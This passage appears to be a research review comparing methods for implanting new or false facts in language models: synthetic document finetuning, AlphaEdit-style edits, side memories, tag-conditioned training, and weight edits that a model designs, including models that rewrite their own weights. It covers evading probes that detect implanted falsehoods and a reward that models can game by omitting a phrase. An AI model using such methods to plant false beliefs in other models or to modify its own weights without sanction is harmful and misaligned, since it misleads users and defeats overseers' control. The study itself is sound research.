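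In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 more facts out of the training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. But with finetuning, it missed all of those dated after the cut-off and three of the five dated before it, so the model represented these much as it did genuine knowledge.

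Even when a probe can pick out a false fact, the model may still treat it as true. The probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

### Why inverse-cube gravity failed

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. The law even affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to find what was wrong with a text asserting the law, the model correctly identified the law as false. A test with only physics problems would not have shown this.

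The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training helped to predict such failures. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the false option. Across the 24 facts, this measure explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted the scores less well. The strength of a learned association therefore affects how hard it is to replace, even when training on thousands of documents.

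Models typically began to learn false facts with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Results for egregiously false facts kept improving up to 40,000 documents. Repeating 2,000 documents to reach the same total amount of training worked well for plausible facts, but for one egregious fact it lowered the score on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

Varying the training documents mattered more for using a fact than for repeating it. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on 40,000 varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks. Making the documents look more realistic or attributing their claims to credible people and institutions had little effect.

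### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

The comparison was a reasonable test of which method can implant a detailed story. The researchers refined all three methods, and giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent gain.

This was a much less fair test of whether someone can edit a single fact. AlphaEdit works best with a short subject and a short answer, and a claim about the vote on Kansas's 2022 abortion amendment has neither. The sentence "the amendment passed" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing details changes the key under which AlphaEdit stores the answer. Splitting one story into many claims also produces several edits about the same subject, and Duan and colleagues found that such edits interfere with one another.

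The fine-tuning data also contained far more information. The documents came from a description that included the fact's likely consequences, so some of what counted as generality may have been close to the training text. In Shi's comparison, which tested whether models could use one new fact to answer a two-step question, AlphaEdit beat ordinary fine-tuning in all three models.

The finetuning adapters normally had rank 64. In a further experiment with rank-one adapters, the same rank as a ROME update, finetuning implanted facts much less well after one pass through the documents but did well after ten. A low-rank update can therefore change a model deeply if the training text is rich enough. However, the adapters may have changed many more matrices than ROME, which changes only one.

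### What training on one false fact does to the rest

Synthetic document finetuning can make a model bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. In an early version of the method, models mentioned the fact in answers to distantly related questions and could sometimes name it when asked what they had recently been finetuned on. They named it about as often when asked for something true as when asked for something false, so they probably did not recognize that it was false.

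Adding ordinary web pages reduced the problem. Placing a marker before each synthetic document and leaving the marker out of the training loss also helped, by teaching the model to associate the documents' style and subject with the marker. The final models still mentioned the fact somewhat more often than the original model did.

A less obvious side effect concerns the line between real and fictional things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities were real, and calculated

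reality separation = average *P*(real) for real entities − average *P*(real) for fictional entities

A score of 1 means the model separates the two perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all. The fictional entities included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and invented ones, such as a substance called orrenite. Models finetuned on documents about one false fact lost much of the original model's ability to make this distinction. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within noise of the original model's, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. The main results came from Qwen3-8B, and a larger model might be less affected.

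### One model for any fact in a tag

Each new set of facts normally needs its own finetuning run, so Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept any fact inside a tag in the prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with 200 to 500 documents for each. Every training example gave a fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They computed the training loss only on the document.

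The training data also included ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, and true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that a fact was false. The researchers then tested the model on facts it had never seen in training, and again counted only responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt.

On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. More than two thirds of the gain came with the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

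The model was more easily argued out of these facts than a model finetuned on each one separately. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The tagged facts held up better than facts in an ordinary prompt, but were weakest when they were egregiously false or concerned events after the model's training cut-off. The model had no knowledge of its own about these later events and tended to attribute the facts to the prompt.

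Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of separate finetuning on some tests. But the reward was nearly the same as the main measure of belief. A model can earn the reward just by leaving out the words "the provided facts", so a high score after this training is weaker evidence that the model believes the fact.

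They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates internal states in the middle layers into vocabulary tokens, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The lens showed many of these words when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained models it showed about as few for a tagged falsehood as for a true fact. The count also fell somewhat for untagged false statements, so training may have weakened this signal in general.

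This training changes how the model treats a prompt, without adding individual test facts to the weights. The method is more relevant to conflicts between context and memory than to whether a stored association can be replaced. The trained model kept most of the original model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones.

### Background stories and isolated facts

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require a new fact as an intermediate step. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, the model might practise on "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"

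Gemini 3 wrote a short background story for each fact. One copy of the model, the teacher, answered the practice questions with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's probabilities, usually without seeing the story. Without the story, the student could match them only by storing the new information in its adapters.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on false facts from MQuAKE. "Direct" questions ask for the edited fact, and "multi-step" questions have answers that depend on it. The model either gave only an answer or reasoned step by step first.

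| Method | Direct, answer only | Direct, with reasoning | Multi-step, answer only | Multi-step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 99.8% | 75.5% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 98.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
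| The same, also trained on the teacher's reasoning | not tested | 97.9% | not tested | 83.0% |

The third and fourth rows use the same training procedure with different questions. The 53-point gap between them on multi-step answers is therefore good evidence that practice in using a fact matters. Rewording the test questions made little difference, though they were still the same kind of questions as those used in practice.

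AlphaEdit's fall from 97.6% to 35.5% on direct questions matters because it occurs in the mode many current models use by default. The cause may be that the text the model writes before repeating the subject's name changes the key. Gao and colleagues also inserted all the facts together, which is harder for AlphaEdit than a single edit. In Shi's tests on smaller models, AlphaEdit ranked well above training on self-written multi-step questions.

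Reasoning also made models revert to old knowledge after further training. One model's reasoning included the implanted claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, but then labelled it fictional and went back to the earlier knowledge. Training on the teacher's reasoning largely prevented this for implausible facts. For realistic updates, such as a new chief executive with an invented biography, that training was unnecessary and often harmful. The multi-step score with reasoning was 89.8% with that training, compared with 94.4% without it.

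The realistic updates also show that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to do more than repeat new facts. After fine-tuning only on direct questions, the model correctly answered 86.5% of multi-step questions about these updates, compared with 4.3% after AlphaEdit. The fine-tuned model scored only 36.5% on questions that needed two or three new facts at once.

Replacing the stories with isolated facts lowered the scores, most of all when the student learned from the teacher's reasoning. When given an isolated claim, the teacher often wrote that the claim was doubtful but that it had to go along with what the user had provided. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

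Every method damaged some of the model's other knowledge. The unedited model correctly answered 96.5% of questions about neighbouring MQuAKE facts. In answer-only mode, this fell to 83.3% after multi-step training, 76.1% after AlphaEdit and 52.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. MMLU scores did not fall after the story training.

### A comparison that favours editing

In *KnowledgeSmith*, a broader study, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. They tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They compared it with ReLearn, an unlearning method that they set up to redirect the model to a new answer instead of only removing the old one. Their questions covered general concepts, subtopics and specific details in biology, economics, history and physics.

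Editing changed more of the intended answers than unlearning did, but also more of the answers that should have stayed the same. In an analysis of open-ended answers, changes spread too far in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. Answers contradicted related knowledge in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning. The old answer remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. History facts were harder to change than facts in the other three subjects.

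In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers added fine-tuning with low-rank adapters and judged it too unstable for repeated updates, but the evidence for this is thin. With ten training examples, accuracy on the intended changes was 16.7% for each of the other two methods and 25% for AlphaEdit, which is what random guessing would give on four-option questions. After 1,000 examples, fine-tuning's accuracy on the intended changes had fallen to 12.5%, but its accuracy on unrelated subjects had dropped only from 63.0% to 61.6%.

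Luo and colleagues also write that edits to specific details can reach near-perfect accuracy, but their plot of accuracy by level of detail runs only from about 20% to 24%. Their results are better evidence that changes spread unevenly than that one method is best. They complicate the usual ranking of methods by computing time, because 1,000 examples on one H100 processor took about 6 hours with AlphaEdit and 0.2 hours with unlearning.

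### Full retraining

None of these studies retrained a large model from scratch to change one fact. Slocum and colleagues describe training on an edited version of the original text as the natural ideal for such changes, but they did not test it. Claims that retraining would do better than editing are therefore predictions.

Kandpal and colleagues ran the closest experiment, in which they retrained a model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. But they did not replace one answer with another, and they deleted far more text than a single correction would.

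There is reason to expect full retraining to work better. The implanted facts that probes could not distinguish from genuine knowledge were mostly those that nothing in the original training contradicted, and retraining on consistently altered text would remove the contradictions for every new fact. But someone would first have to find and change all the text that supports the old fact, including passages that only imply it. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris would mean rewriting travel guides, histories of Seattle and photo captions. If the new fact were that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, it would be unclear how much text had to change.

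Full retraining is too expensive to do casually. The final training run for Llama 3.3 cost at least $10 million, while generating the text for synthetic document finetuning cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5. The finetuning used about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, roughly one token for every 750,000 in Llama 3.3's original training.

A useful experiment could be much smaller. Researchers could train two models of about a billion weights each on the same text, with one fact changed throughout the second model's copy, then edit the changed fact into the first model. Comparing the two on the belief-depth tests would show how close editing comes to training on the fact from the start.

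### When a model designs the edit

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues showed that language models can improve other models, and sometimes themselves, by rewriting weights without any training. They asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra changed about 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

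The small model had often repeated itself until it reached the token limit. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two MLP layers and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, according to project records cited in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026). Accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the task had been to improve mathematics.

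The patch was small, but finding it took 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage. The edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. The same procedure barely helped a small Gemma model that seldom repeated itself, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) adds that, in an audit, changing the model's settings recovered much of the performance.

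In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It increased one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The 9-billion-weight model in the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

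In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe a similar process over five generations, each edited by the one before. They report that accuracy on unseen problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

These results don't show that a few weights can hold a new fact. An earlier edit by the 27B model makes the difference clear, because it has a form close to ROME's:

*W*′ = *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *u* is the direction that separated unfinished answers from finished ones. For any input *k*, the output changes by

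−0.05*u*(*u*ᵀ*Wk*)

The edit weakens the same direction for every prompt whose output contains it, which is desirable when the fault is general. But an edit that changes the location a model gives for the Space Needle should leave other landmarks alone. ROME tries to do this by making the change depend on the subject's key.

The two kinds of edit also differ in what the model already knows. At the start of the session that produced this edit, 96% of the answers the 27B model finished were correct, but it left 80.5% of its answers unfinished, so it needed help stopping. When a model has learned "Seattle", an edit that changes the answer to "Paris" has to supply the new answer. A small patch can also have a broad effect. ROME changes 0.7% of GPT-2 XL to alter one fact, a far larger share than Astra changed to improve a range of tasks.

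None of the eight experiments by Takehi and colleagues edited a fact. Fan and colleagues describe edits that targeted unfinished answers and, in a separate test, a matrix they had deliberately damaged. In that test, the model correctly identified the damaged matrix. Its change to that matrix alone raised accuracy from zero to 55.0%, while its changes to 19 others did not repair the damaged copy. But the researchers had put the entire fault in one matrix, and no one knows whether a fact ever has a single cause.

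A follow-up project did add facts, as Kim describes in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*. The model combines a small trained network with large tables of word statistics, built by a program that a language model wrote. Writing new facts into the tables failed because the last few words before an answer are usually the same for many questions. Kim instead stored the facts in a separate layer, which raises the score of a stored answer only when the subject's name appears in the last 64 tokens and the model's internal state closely matches a saved one.

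After 10,000 updates, this layer answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, and left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged. A fine-tuned model recalled at most 36.3% of the edits, and fine-tuning ruined its ability to predict ordinary text. However, the layer is a side memory, like GRACE, and doesn't change the learned associations.

### The methods side by side

The costs below come from different models and hardware, so they indicate scale only.

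| Method | Cost | Reach | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | A few tokens per query | Related tasks, often with the prompt cited as the source | Lasts as long as the prompt; often gives way to argument | None in the weights |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Seconds per fact | Direct questions; mixed results on two-step questions | Later training can erase it; prompts and masks can bring back the old answer | Changes neighbouring facts; damage grows with more edits |
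| Side memory | 12 milliseconds per fact in Kim's model | Only prompts that trigger it | Until someone deletes the record | Few if the trigger is precise; the old association remains |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | A short training run | 24% to 87% of multi-step questions, depending on the facts | Direct recall survives step-by-step reasoning | Can damage many neighbouring facts |
| Stories and multi-step practice | Generated stories and questions, plus a training run | 83% to 94% of multi-step questions with the better training format | Modest losses over five batches; implausible facts can revert during reasoning | Some loss of neighbouring facts |
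| Synthetic document finetuning | About $80 of generated text per fact, plus a training run | Related tasks and indirect estimates | Withstands argument unless the fact is egregious | Unprompted mentions; can blur real and fictional entities |
| Prompt-conditioned finetuning | One large training run, then a tag in each prompt | Belief rate of 0.86 on simple questions about unseen facts | Lasts as long as the tag; weaker under push-back | Keeps most of the distinction between real and fictional |
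| Weight edits designed by a model | 20.3 hours for the Qwen patch | General faults; untested on single facts in ordinary weights | Stays in the weights; effect of later training unknown | Acts across many tasks; failed edits can disable the model |
| Full retraining | At least $10 million for a 70-billion-weight model | Untested for one altered fact | Part of the new model from the start | Replaces every weight, so other answers may change too |
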